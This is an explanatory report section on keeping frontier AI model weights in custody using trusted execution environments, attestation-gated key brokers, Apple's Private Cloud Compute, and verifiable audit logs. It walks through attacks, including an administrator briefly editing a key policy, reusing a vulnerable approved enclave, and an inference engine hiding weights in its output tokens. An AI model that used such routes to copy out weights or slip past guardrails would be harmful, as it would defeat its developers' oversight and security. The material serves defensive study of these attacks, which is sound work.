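An accelerator with no security features can still work with a processor TEE, but the protection is much weaker. If it is connected to a confidential VM like any other device, the VM has to send the weights through shared memory unencrypted, because the accelerator can't use them otherwise, and the hypervisor can copy them there. The VM also has no signed report showing that the device is the accelerator it appears to be rather than something that records whatever it receives.

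Gu and colleagues describe several attempts to secure ordinary GPUs, made before or around the time of NVIDIA's own solution. HIX changed the connection between processor and GPU but did not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. Graviton redesigned the GPU's command processor, but its designers could only emulate the new version because they could not modify NVIDIA's chips. SAGE used an Intel enclave to check the GPU from outside, and Honeycomb analysed GPU programs before allowing them to run. SAGE and Honeycomb needed no new hardware, but software cannot give a finished chip an identity key or an encryption engine at its border.

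Another way to protect weights on an accelerator is to lock down the whole server, so that only approved software starts on the host and no administrator can log in. If the accelerator cannot decrypt the weights, they still cross the bus unencrypted, but no software on the host should be able to copy them. This protects against a careless or dishonest administrator as long as the lockdown holds. It does not stop someone who attaches a probe to the bus. The evidence for the lockdown covers the host and includes no signature from the accelerator.

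### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Google runs its Gemini models on its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Since the sixth generation, Trillium, it has protected some of them for Private AI Compute, a service that processes personal data from users' devices in the cloud. The Hacker News (2025) reported that both the processor and TPU workloads rely on an AMD-based TEE. Google describes the TPU side more cautiously, as a "hardened TPU platform" with properties comparable to those of a typical TEE. Google says that only attested workloads run on these machines, that administrators cannot get into them, and that the machines attest to each other before exchanging data. These are useful protections against Google's own staff, but outsiders must find out for themselves how the platform differs from a TEE.

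Google announced the TPU 8tx, a TPU system for confidential computing, in November 2026. It uses the same accelerator chip as the TPU 8t, Google's system for large-scale training, but pairs it with AMD processors instead of Google's Axion chips. According to AMD, its SEV technology checks each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory, and the weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU. If the product works as AMD describes, it would offer roughly what NVIDIA plans with Trusted I/O. Google claims almost no loss of speed.

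Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists the 8tx as coming soon, so customers cannot use it yet. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google has not published key security details and that, according to its documentation, TPUs cannot currently be attached to confidential VMs. With an AMD host, an outsider checking on Gemini would not have to trust Google for the processor's report. But Google would presumably still vouch for the TPU, so the outsider would depend on the company being checked for half of the evidence.

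Amazon's Trainium chips also run frontier models, but the Nitro Enclaves described earlier do not establish whether the weights on those chips are in custody, because a Nitro report covers the software in the enclave, not an accelerator elsewhere in the server. To offer attestation for weights on Trainium, a developer would have to provide a signed statement that covers the chip and its firmware, and explain what protects the link between the chip and its host.

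## Releasing decryption keys only to attested machines

A server that fails attestation keeps running, and if it already holds readable weights, they can still be stolen. To prevent this, the developer has to store the weights encrypted and withhold the decryption key until the machine passes. A key broker, a service that holds decryption keys, releases the key only to machines whose attestation satisfies a policy.

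OpenAI made a prominent early call for this in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024). It wanted GPUs that could prove they were genuine and weights that stayed encrypted until they reached a GPU. It also wanted developers to be able to encrypt weights for particular GPUs, so that only hardware belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. OpenAI noted that CPUs had long offered similar protection, but it called the GPU version nascent, expected it to have flaws, and described its success as "far from given."

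With NVIDIA's H100, the confidential VM has to decrypt the weights before they reach the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a stricter alternative in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. The main processor would only forward data it cannot read, so it would not need a TEE.

### How a machine gets the key

The usual method is envelope encryption, which uses two keys. The developer encrypts the weight file with a data key, encrypts the data key with a wrapping key, and stores the wrapped data key next to the weights. The wrapping key stays with the broker. The broker never has to handle terabytes of weights, only a data key of a few dozen bytes. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage, which needs less protection than the TEE. (The readable file that the developer started from is a separate problem, which no key policy solves.)

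In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a TEE gets access to the weights as follows:

1. The TEE copies in the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key.
2. It generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report.
3. It opens a secure connection to the broker and sends the report and the wrapped data key.
4. The broker checks the report, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
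5. The TEE recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

All these messages pass through programs on the host, which may be hostile. The temporary key pair works here as it does against relay attacks, so the host can block the messages but cannot read the data key.

The program in the TEE cannot contain a built-in key, because its image is usually not secret and anyone who had the image could extract the key. The program is therefore a general loader that has no information about the model until the broker responds, and a developer can use the same loader for many models.

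The broker has to check every part of the report, including the debug flag. If it validates signatures incorrectly, an attacker can replace the loader with a malicious program and still receive the key.

### Who takes part in the decision

In practice, several services often share the broker's work. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. An agent inside the confidential VM sends its evidence to the broker, which forwards it to an attestation service. That service compares the evidence with reference values from another service, and may send part of it to NVIDIA or Intel for checking. If everything matches, the broker gives the agent a token, which the agent exchanges for the key.

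The release policy is therefore spread over several places. An attacker who cannot edit the broker's rules might get the same result by adding a malicious program's hash to the reference values.

NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* says that the provider of the confidential computing software and the platform's operator control the runtime policy and the broker's configuration. It counts the policy and the configuration as part of the trust boundary and warns that changing them can change whether a key is released. This fits poorly with the design's aim of treating the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted. If the platform's operator also owns the servers, the design protects the weights from the operator's machines but not from the employees who configure the broker.

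A policy can also be too coarse, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains. The company sells a version of Kubernetes in which each node, a machine that runs many programs, is a confidential VM. The attestation report covers what the node loaded at launch, but not the programs Kubernetes starts later. Two programs on one node would therefore present the same report, and a broker relying on it could give the model's key to the wrong one. To prevent this, Confidential AI had to give each program its own verifiable identity. In its example, a program with a different image, or with the right image but different start-up options, gets the encrypted weights but no key.

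### Where the broker runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the broker. The choice determines who can get the weights without defeating any hardware.

| Where the broker runs | Who can defeat it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | The provider, or anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account | Trusting the provider and the account |
| A machine the developer controls | The developer's own staff, or an intruder on that machine | Securing the connection, protecting the keys and checking reports correctly |
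| Inside the TEE | Someone who finds a flaw in the broker's code or the TEE | Keeping the key when the TEE restarts |

The cloud provider's key management service is the most convenient option, and some of these services can already check attestation reports. But the provider hosts the service and could bypass its policies, so a developer that uses TEEs to keep its weights from the provider gains little protection if it leaves the wrapping key with that provider.

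If the developer runs the broker on its own machine, it no longer depends on the cloud provider for the key. In October 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, announced a similar option. Customers could encrypt stored data with keys from a system they already run, and could require valid attestation before that system releases a secret. At that point, CoreWeave was still only planning to offer confidential computing on its GPUs, which would protect the weights in use.

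Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a developer can eliminate the risk of an attacker editing the policy by running its own broker. This is true of an attacker in the cloud account, but whoever administers the developer's machine can still change its rules. The two companies also point out that if anyone other than the model's owner runs a broker protected only by software, the assurance breaks, because whoever runs the host can decrypt the weights. An outsider who doubts the developer can make the same objection to a broker the developer runs.

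If the broker runs inside the TEE, as RAND's two highest security levels effectively require, no administrator holds the wrapping key. This arrangement also best protects the policy against changes, provided the rules are part of the measured software. Changing the rules would then change the broker's measurement, and the modified broker would start without the key. If the broker reads its rules from an unmeasured file, an administrator can still edit them.

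Some TEEs have no persistent storage. A broker can hold the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that is kept running, but if that TEE stops, the key is lost and the weights can't be decrypted. A careful developer will therefore want a backup of the key or another copy of the weights, and an outsider checking that the weights stay in controlled environments would need to know where that backup is.

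### A compromised administrator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrate the weakness of the cloud option with an example in which an attacker takes over a developer's AWS administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, and edits its policy to let the account decrypt them.

Suppose the policy normally lets only TEEs running a program with the hash e973 use the wrapping key, and the attacker works quickly:

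| Time | What the attacker does | Who may use the wrapping key | Reports from the TEEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Downloads the encrypted weights | TEEs with hash e973 | Valid |
| 9:05 | Edits the policy | TEEs with hash e973, and the administrator | Valid |
| 9:06 | Has the service unwrap the data key | TEEs with hash e973, and the administrator | Valid |
| 9:10 | Restores the old policy | TEEs with hash e973 | Valid |

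The attacker can then decrypt the weights on any computer, even though every TEE worked as designed and signed only accurate reports. An auditor who read the policy at 9:00 and again at 9:10 would find the same text. The only traces are in the logs, which should show a large download, two edits to the policy and a decryption request that did not come from a TEE.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key service to decrypt weights. For particularly dangerous models, they suggest keeping the service offline and connecting it only when a TEE has to load the weights. Had the service been offline at 9:06, the attacker could not have queried it unless the stolen account could also bring it online.

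A dishonest administrator could do the same with their own account, and so could the developer. It wouldn't be an attack if the developer did it, because the developer has the right to edit its own policy.

### Retired software and stolen ciphertext

Ordinary updates to the software in the TEE also require policy changes, because each update produces a new measurement. Developers are unlikely to forget to add the new measurement, since the updated servers would get no key without it, but they can easily forget to remove the old one, because everything keeps working if it stays.

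Leaving a vulnerable version of a program on the approved list allows an attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Suppose version 12 of a loader has a bug that lets an attacker take control of it with a malformed input. The developer fixes the bug in version 13 but leaves version 12 on the approved list. An attacker who controls a host starts version 12 in a genuine TEE, which receives the key because its attestation report is valid. The attacker then uses the bug to read the weights.

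Removing version 12 from the policy stops the broker from releasing the key to it again, but machines that already have the key keep it, so the developer must also shut those machines down. If an attacker has already exploited one of them, the weights have been stolen, and changing the keys will not protect the stolen copy.

With envelope encryption, replacing a wrapping key (key rotation) takes little computation, because the broker only unwraps the data key and wraps it again with the new key, leaving the encrypted weights unchanged. Rotation limits the damage if someone later steals the wrapping key, but it doesn't help if the thief already has the data key. In that case, the developer has to encrypt the whole file again, which protects only the new file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for too many copies of a model. They add that a cipher can safely encrypt only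 a limited amount of data with one key, and that weights may reach this limit sooner than other files because they are so large.

A thief may also take the encrypted weights without any key and wait for a way to decrypt them, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A break-in at the key broker, a weakness in the cipher, or a quantum computer might eventually provide one. If the thief also took the wrapped data key, rotating the wrapping key helps only if the developer destroys every copy of the old one.

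Weight custody concerns readable copies, so a custody claim is still true when someone steals the encrypted file. It could become false years later if someone decrypts the stolen copy, even if no one touches the developer's machines again.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Most of these problems become harder when a developer installs its model on a customer's servers, as some customers now ask. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open specification for this case, the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a developer preview with a Python software kit and 91 public tests.

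A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for decrypting them, such as acceptable software measurements and required hardware evidence. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes a system in which the model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. The broker records in advance which manifest it will accept, because otherwise an attacker could write one with looser conditions and sign it with their own keys.

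The exchange resembles the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The broker first issues a single-use challenge (a nonce), and the TEE's report must include the nonce, the software's measurement and the temporary public key. The policy can also require evidence from the GPU.

The specification also requires the TEE to renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to do so, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key from memory. This partly addresses the problem of keys that have already been released, but it depends on the software in the TEE enforcing the rule and having a reliable clock. Siddique concedes that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the memory was wiped.

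OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of the software kit matched across 5,948 files. That match is useful evidence that others can reproduce the package, but it is not evidence about the hardware.

The public can check much less. According to Help Net Security, the demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests, split into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, use invented root certificates and leave out the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Passing them shows that the reference code makes the right decision for a given input. A developer has to test a real server to find out whether it would get the key only when it should.

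Siddique reports one such run for the Agentic AI Foundation. The broker released the placeholder key when the measurement was on the approved list and withheld it when he changed the measurement. He calls the test suite a "reference self-test, not independent certification." He also argues that an open format needs independent implementations, but none seems to have appeared by early October 2026, and the manifest has drawn little visible reaction outside the trade press. Its design is reasonable, but the only hardware results reported so far come from its maker.

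### The policy as part of the evidence

Anyone who can change the release policy can take the weights out, so besides checking the TEEs, an outsider needs to see the policy, find out who can change it, and confirm that the broker follows it.

A signed manifest lets a reviewer read the conditions that the parties approved. It does not show that the key broker applies them, because the broker's operator decides which manifest to accept and might release the key by some other route. The broker must therefore provide its own evidence, for example by running in a TEE with its rules included in the measurement. Confidential AI's design runs the broker in a confidential VM.

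Two signatures are a safeguard when the builder and the custodian are different companies. But a developer that serves its own model from its own data centre may be both, and then the second signature adds nothing. An auditor could replace the custodian, so that the developer could not change the policy alone. But the auditor would then run the broker, and could decrypt the weights if it obtained the encrypted file. Few developers would accept this unless the broker ran in a TEE that even the auditor could not open.

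The current policy is also not enough for an outsider, as the ten-minute attack shows. The outsider needs every version of the policy since the developer first encrypted the weights, and a log that records every use of the wrapping key and that the developer cannot rewrite. They can then match the log against the attestation reports. If the broker unwrapped the data key 1,000 times and the developer can produce valid reports for only 998, two releases are unexplained.

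OPAQUE's other recent project addresses part of this. In August, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, an open format developed with AMD, Intel and others for recording evidence about an AI system's run, including the policies that governed it. These records could show an outsider which rules applied when a given server answered a given request. But the attacker in the example decrypted the weights on a computer that would never produce a TRACE record, so only the broker's own log could reveal the theft.

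## Showing that the attested software does not leak the weights

A key broker that works perfectly still gives the weights to any program with an approved hash, so the protection is only as good as the reasons for approving it. Suppose again that the approved application has the hash e973. Four steps connect that hash to a program that keeps the weights in:

1. A reviewer reads the source code and traces every path by which data can leave the program.
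2. The reviewer builds the program from that source and gets e973.
3. Someone publishes e973 together with the version of the source it stands for.
4. The key broker, and any other verifier, accepts e973 and rejects everything else.

If nobody reads the source, e973 identifies a program whose behaviour is unknown. Without the rebuild, the reviewer may have approved code that differs from what the servers run. Without publication, a developer could show one hash to an auditor and give the broker another. If the broker also accepts other hashes, an unreviewed program can get the key.

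To allow review of the software, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either sharing its source code between the model's owner and the cloud provider or making it public. Regulators and members of the public can't inspect code shared only between those two parties, so they need open source, special access, or a reviewer they trust.

### Matching the source to the binary

People review source code, but computers run the binary that a compiler makes from it. Someone who tampers with the build can add a way to steal the weights, even if every reviewer has approved the source.

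The parties can't all rely on a build that one of them controls. A developer that builds the program could hide a function in it that reveals customers' data, and a cloud provider that builds it could hide one that reveals the weights. An outsider who doubts the developer can't rely on the developer's build either. A developer that worries only about thieves can rely on its own build, as long as nobody has broken into its build machines.

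Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three routes to what they call binary assurance. The most direct is a reproducible build, which gives the same binary each time. One party builds the program and publishes the binary, and the others repeat the build and compare the results. Compiling the program, making the container image and packaging the enclave must all be reproducible, because a timestamp added at any step would change the final hash. The build tool Bazel supports reproducible builds for Google's Confidential Space, which runs programs in confidential VMs.

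If a build compiled from the source does not exactly match the published binary, an analyst can compare the two using a tool such as BinDiff and judge whether the differences matter. This binary analysis requires more skill than comparing hashes, and its result is an expert's opinion.

The parties can also use a binary from a third party or an open-source project that publishes evidence that the binary is sound. That evidence still has to come from a method such as a reproducible build or binary analysis, so the parties save work but have to trust whoever produced the evidence.

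Even perfectly matching builds do not rule out a compromised build tool, because the builds will also match if every party downloads the same tampered compiler. This risk is realistic, since speakers at the 2016 Black Hat security conference showed that developers downloaded the tools for building SGX enclaves from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection.

### How approved software can leak

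The software could leak the weights most simply through a function written to export them. Engineers have ordinary reasons to want one, such as moving a model between servers or saving a fine-tuned version. RAND's condition that the code must have no way to output the weights rules out such a function, and a reviewer can find one in the source. The reviewer also has to check which outside services the program can reach. On AWS, a proxy outside the Nitro Enclave applies the list of permitted services, so the enclave's hash does not cover that list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the list may be too permissive or out of date.

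Bugs are harder to find. An inference program has to read prompts, weight files and replies from the key broker, all of which reach it through the host. If the program mishandles a malformed input, an attacker may be able to run commands inside the TEE or read parts of its memory. The enclave's code for looking up network addresses and opening encrypted connections can also be attacked, because an attacker on the host can pose as the server at the other end. A bug in the Linux kernel or a library such as PyTorch could expose the weights too.

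Engineers also need to find out why a program failed. Google Cloud offers a debug image for Confidential Space, separate from the production image, that lets them log in to the VM after the program finishes. If a broker released the key to the debug image, those engineers might be able to recover the weights. Confidential Space can also send whatever a program prints, including its error messages, to Google's logging service, so a program that prints its memory when it crashes could leak weights into the logs.

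An update can introduce any of these problems. A developer trying to end an outage may add a new hash to the broker's list before anyone has read the change, and the new version then passes every check.

Designers can make the review easier by leaving features out of the program. For example, a reviewer can confirm much more easily that a program has no remote shell, which would give an administrator a command line, than that nobody will misuse one. Designers can also give the program a single output function that returns only text of limited length, restrict log entries to fixed formats, and include the program's settings in the measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

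### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses many of these ideas in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. PCC is meant to keep users' data from everyone else, including Apple's staff. Its stated requirements do not include protecting the model's weights.

Apple's 2024 design post *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers, called nodes, that have no remote shell or debugging tools. A node runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while it is running. Nodes have no general-purpose logging, so only records in formats that Apple has specified and audited can leave a node.

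Apple enters the measurements of every production build in a transparency log, a public append-only record in which later changes or removals can be detected. A user's device encrypts its request only to nodes whose attested measurements match a release in the log. To run a build that copied users' prompts, Apple would have to list it publicly first.

Apple also promised to publish each software image within 90 days of listing it, or when the related software updates come out, whichever is sooner. A device checks that Apple has listed a build but not whether anyone has reviewed it, so it may trust the build for up to three months before researchers can inspect it.

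Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024) introduced a research environment that runs the node software in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can download each release, check the log, send requests to demonstration models, and modify the software. Apple offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network.

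Apple publishes the binaries that its nodes run, but source code for only some components, including the code that checks attestation and the program that filters logs. Because researchers have the binaries, they don't need a reproducible build to know they are examining the right program. However, they have to work out what most of it does from machine code, which is much slower to read than source.

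A software log also does not show how Apple prepares its servers. For that, Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025) includes an assurance report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young on the provisioning system, covering the year to July 2025.

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. This hardware is much closer to what other companies use to run large models. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders must be able to inspect all the software, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application, and Apple will publish all the binaries. A separate process first reads the network data for each request, which limits the damage from a parsing bug, and another confidential VM holds the attested keys. Apple said it would phase in the full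 protections over a summer preview. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for the service.

### What researchers found in PCC

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Sentry, July 2026), a post by the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj on his company's blog, describes a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC node when it starts. The program unpacked certain archives without checking where their files would end up, so an attacker who could supply the node's configuration could write files anywhere with full administrator rights. In the published source, the function that should have validated the configuration was empty.

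Selmanaj used the flaw to plant a settings file that sent some of the node's logs to his own server. The logs he received included details such as each request's token count and task type, but no prompt text. He worked in Apple's research environment and did not touch production servers. Apple paid him $150,000 and fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3, according to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026).

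The attestation did not reveal Selmanaj's tampering. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* reports that a tampered node and a clean one gave the same result, because attestation covered the installed software but not files that an attacker added by another route. The Space Lab says only that the fields Selmanaj could inspect were the same. Apple had written that the attestation includes all code on the node, which could still have been true because he planted a settings file. On a server holding valuable weights, a setting that decides where data goes matters as much as the code that sends it.

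Settings also decide which parts of the reviewed code run. Researchers at Ohio State University found that PCC nodes contained code to check the long-lived tokens that devices use to get access, but a setting turned the check off by default. Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* (2026) notes that Apple's documentation had described the check as reserved for future use against abuse. The weakness let attackers use another person's allowance but did not expose anyone's prompts. Still, a reviewer who assumed from the code that the check was active would have been wrong.

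Both findings support Apple's decision to let researchers inspect its software. They also show that publishing software does not by itself make it safe, because Apple's devices accepted the vulnerable builds until someone found the flaw.

### From user data to weights

Some of PCC's protections would work just as well for weights, and others would not.

| Feature of PCC | What it does for user data | What it could do for weights |
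|---|---|---|
| Public log of builds | Devices send requests only to listed builds | A key broker could release keys only to listed builds |
| No shell, fixed log formats | Staff cannot read prompts on a node | Staff could not copy weights from a running server |
| Deletion after each request | Little data remains for a later intruder | Nothing, because the weights stay loaded |
| Spreading requests over many nodes | One compromised node exposes few requests | Little, because one server may hold all the weights |

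The party that enforces the check also changes. A PCC user's device enforces it by not sending its request to a node that fails. An outsider checking on weights has nothing to withhold, since the developer already has the weights and usually decides which builds its broker accepts. The outsider can still compare the log with the attestation reports and complain about an unlisted build, but only if the developer provides reports for all its servers.

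The research environment runs the node software with demonstration models, so researchers can study how the software handles data without access to the production weights. A developer of a frontier model could in principle publish its inference software in the same way.

### Reviewing a frontier inference stack

Most developers would probably refuse to disclose their inference software because it is a trade secret. It may show how they serve a model cheaply, and it may reveal the architecture, which a thief would need along with the weights. The software is also large and changes often. Weekly updates would give reviewers 52 new hashes a year.

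Apple designed PCC to be small and easy to inspect, but it has grown too. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured a 2026 table of contents for Apple's PCC security guide. The table lists agents that use tools, image generation, speech synthesis and video analysis, and an appendix on the services whose configuration can change while a node is running.

One reply is that reviewers need to examine only the general loader that decrypts and runs the model, not the whole stack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed loader might not need frequent changes. Reviewers could then study one program thoroughly, and the developer could release new models without changing the loader's hash.

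This works only if the program is generic. A model's architecture can arrive as a description that the reviewed program interprets, or as new code that it runs. If it arrives as code, unreviewed software runs next to the decrypted weights, and the loader's hash does not cover that software. Even a weight file can cause this problem, because some older formats can carry Python code that runs when a program opens the file. Developers also gain much of their speed from custom code for each new model, so they may not accept a loader that only interprets descriptions.

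A compromise is to let the large inference engine change freely but confine it, so that everything it sends out passes through a small reviewed program. The engine would have no network access, and the reviewed program would pass on only text. Reviewers would have to examine the confinement and the small program, both of which might change rarely. They could not examine everything that touches the weights, since the GPU's firmware is mostly closed.

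A malicious engine could still hide weights in its answers, though only slowly. A token chosen from about 131,000 possibilities can carry at most 17 bits, so a 500-gigabyte weight file would take at least 235 billion tokens, and at that rate the answers would be gibberish. Hiding one bit in each token of normal-looking text would take 4 trillion tokens, so limits on total outbound traffic could make this impractical.

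The confined design seems the more realistic way to review a frontier system. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not estimate how much code a generic loader would need, and neither the loader nor the confinement helps if the reviewers miss a bug in it.

### What a proof of execution does not prove

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system with a similar structure so that users of an AI agent, a program that acts on its own using a language model, could check that its answers had been screened by a guardrail, a filter that blocks unsafe or false output. A public program containing the guardrail runs in a Nitro Enclave and loads the developer's private agent after the measurement. For each answer, the enclave signs a report covering the program's hash and a hash of the question and answer.

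The researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100 and the answer in 100, and verification detected every change. Running in the enclave made the system about 34% slower on average.

But Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising such a proof as proof of safety. The guardrail makes mistakes, and in their tests the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe material. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also study it and craft an agent whose harmful answers get through. And if the measured program has a bug, the private agent might run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. To reduce this risk, they suggest limiting anything developers load later to prompts, which cannot run as code.

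A reviewed loader keeps the weights from leaking only if it has no exploitable flaw and nothing loaded later can bypass it. Jin and colleagues expect most users to rely on a community's judgment about which guardrails are good, and recommend that verifiers require those. An outsider checking weight custody will probably also depend on specialists who have examined the loader. A loader shared by several developers would be easier to judge than one that a company writes for itself, because more people would have a reason to look for its flaws.

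## Turning attestation reports into evidence an outsider can check

An attestation report is stronger evidence for the party that sent the challenge than for anyone else. Suppose an auditor sends a server a nonce, gets a valid report back two seconds later and forwards it to a regulator. The regulator can check the chip's signature using the manufacturer's public certificates, but it doesn't know when the auditor chose the nonce, whether this server ever holds the model, or how many other servers failed the same check.

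### Making one report useful to many readers

The parties can solve the timing problem by replacing the private nonce with a number that nobody can predict but everybody can look up afterward, such as the output of a public randomness service at noon. A report containing that number must have been created after noon, and if the operator enters it in a transparency log at 12:01, it must have been created before then. Anyone can confirm both limits years later without having sent a challenge. The log also limits forgery, because someone who later extracts a chip's signing key can't add reports to the log's earlier entries.

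Such a log usually arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, and its operator regularly signs a short summary of the whole tree. Changing or deleting an old entry changes the summary, so readers who compare summaries can detect the change. They can also catch an operator that shows different logs to different people, as long as some readers are independent of the developer.

Bicakci's design for grant evaluation produces evidence an outsider can check. Each decision comes with a signed, timestamped bundle that links the hash of the applicant's submission, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the score.

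A log contains only what somebody submits, though. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) raises this problem for automated software audits, since a developer may run many and show only the favourable ones. Imamura proposes that the relying party specify which audits it requires. The same approach works for attestation reports. If 10,000 declared servers must each log a report every day and only 9,990 entries appear, the developer has to explain why ten are missing.

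Few readers will check 10,000 reports a day, so most will rely on an independent verifier that checks them all and publishes signed results. The verifier should keep the original reports, along with the certificates and revocation lists that applied at the time, so that a later reader can reconstruct why a report passed. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes that the attesting machine also supply the code needed to check its evidence. This would help a regulator that receives reports in several manufacturers' formats, but one that distrusts the developer would want to examine that code first.

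### Committing to the weights

To identify the model as well as the program, the developer can publish a hash of the weight file, such as 77d0, which commits the developer to that exact file.

The hash reveals almost nothing about the weights. Nobody can compute the file from it, and guessing the file is infeasible if the file is unpredictable enough, a condition Imamura attaches to all such hashes. A trained model easily meets this condition, but a short settings file might not, so the developer can add a long random value to it before hashing.

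Publishing a hash has some side effects. Competitors can see when the developer changes its model, even without an announcement. A thief can use the hash to prove to buyers that a stolen file is real. An outsider who finds the file on a public website can also use it to prove that custody has failed. Both proofs work only for exact copies, since rounding the weights to four bits changes the hash.

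The hash is also the same however many copies exist, so it is not evidence of custody by itself. It also does not show that the model is any good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, makes this point about recording model hashes on blockchains, noting that knowing a model's identity does not establish that it is trustworthy.

The next step is to link the hash to the model that customers use. Without this link, a developer could publish the hash of a minor model, guard that model carefully and serve its best model from ordinary servers. The program in the TEE can make the link by including the weight file's hash in its attestation reports. Hashing a terabyte of weights at 5 gigabytes a second takes more than three minutes, too long to repeat for each report. In Duddu and He (2026), *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the program therefore hashes the weights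 once at start-up, and later attestations refer to that hash.

Other methods make the link without a TEE. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model. For each request, it also commits to the logits, the scores from which the model picks its next token, so that someone can audit randomly chosen requests later. Even for the largest open models, this requires storing only about 1 kilobyte per token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also checks samples of the computation, because a full cryptographic proof can take hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of weights. These methods could show customers that they got the model they paid for, but they are less useful for custody because an unprotected server could pass the checks.

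Each new version of a model needs its own hash. Developers fine-tune their models, round the weights to run on cheaper hardware and split them across GPUs, and each step produces new files. The log should therefore keep old entries when new ones are added, and each entry should name the version its files were made from. Retired versions have to stay on the list until the developer destroys every readable copy, because they are still worth stealing.

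### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these elements in one protocol for checking a different claim, that a model achieved a certain score on a safety benchmark. The model's provider does not want to hand over the weights, and the auditor does not want to show the test questions to the provider, who could train the model on them. The protocol uses TEEs that start from a public software image, which anyone can inspect and rebuild.

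The protocol has three stages, the first of them optional:

1. Preparation. The TEE publishes an attestation report containing a temporary public key. The provider checks the report and uploads the full model in encrypted form. The program in the TEE produces a quantized version, in which the weights have fewer bits, and hashes both versions. It then logs a report containing the two hashes, returns the quantized model to the provider in encrypted form, and shuts down.
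2. Audit. Another TEE starts in the same way. The provider uploads the encrypted quantized model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that stops the model or the test program from interfering with the rest of the software. It publishes the overall score, logs a report tying the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and shuts down.
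3. Use. A third TEE downloads the logged reports and includes them in its own first report. The provider uploads the model, and the program stops if its hash does not match the logged one. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and gets back the answer with a new report that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The user can keep that last report and later show it to a regulator, for example to prove that a model with a good score gave a dangerous answer.

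The published pseudocode for the second stage mistakenly omits the score from the data that the chip signs, although the text describes the score as included. An implementation that copied the pseudocode would let someone publish a false score next to a valid report.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1, an open model whose 8 billion weights were rounded to four bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic replies. They compared the enclave with two ordinary servers and a GPU that ran the same model at 16 bits.

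| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary server, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary server, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU (NVIDIA L40S) | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

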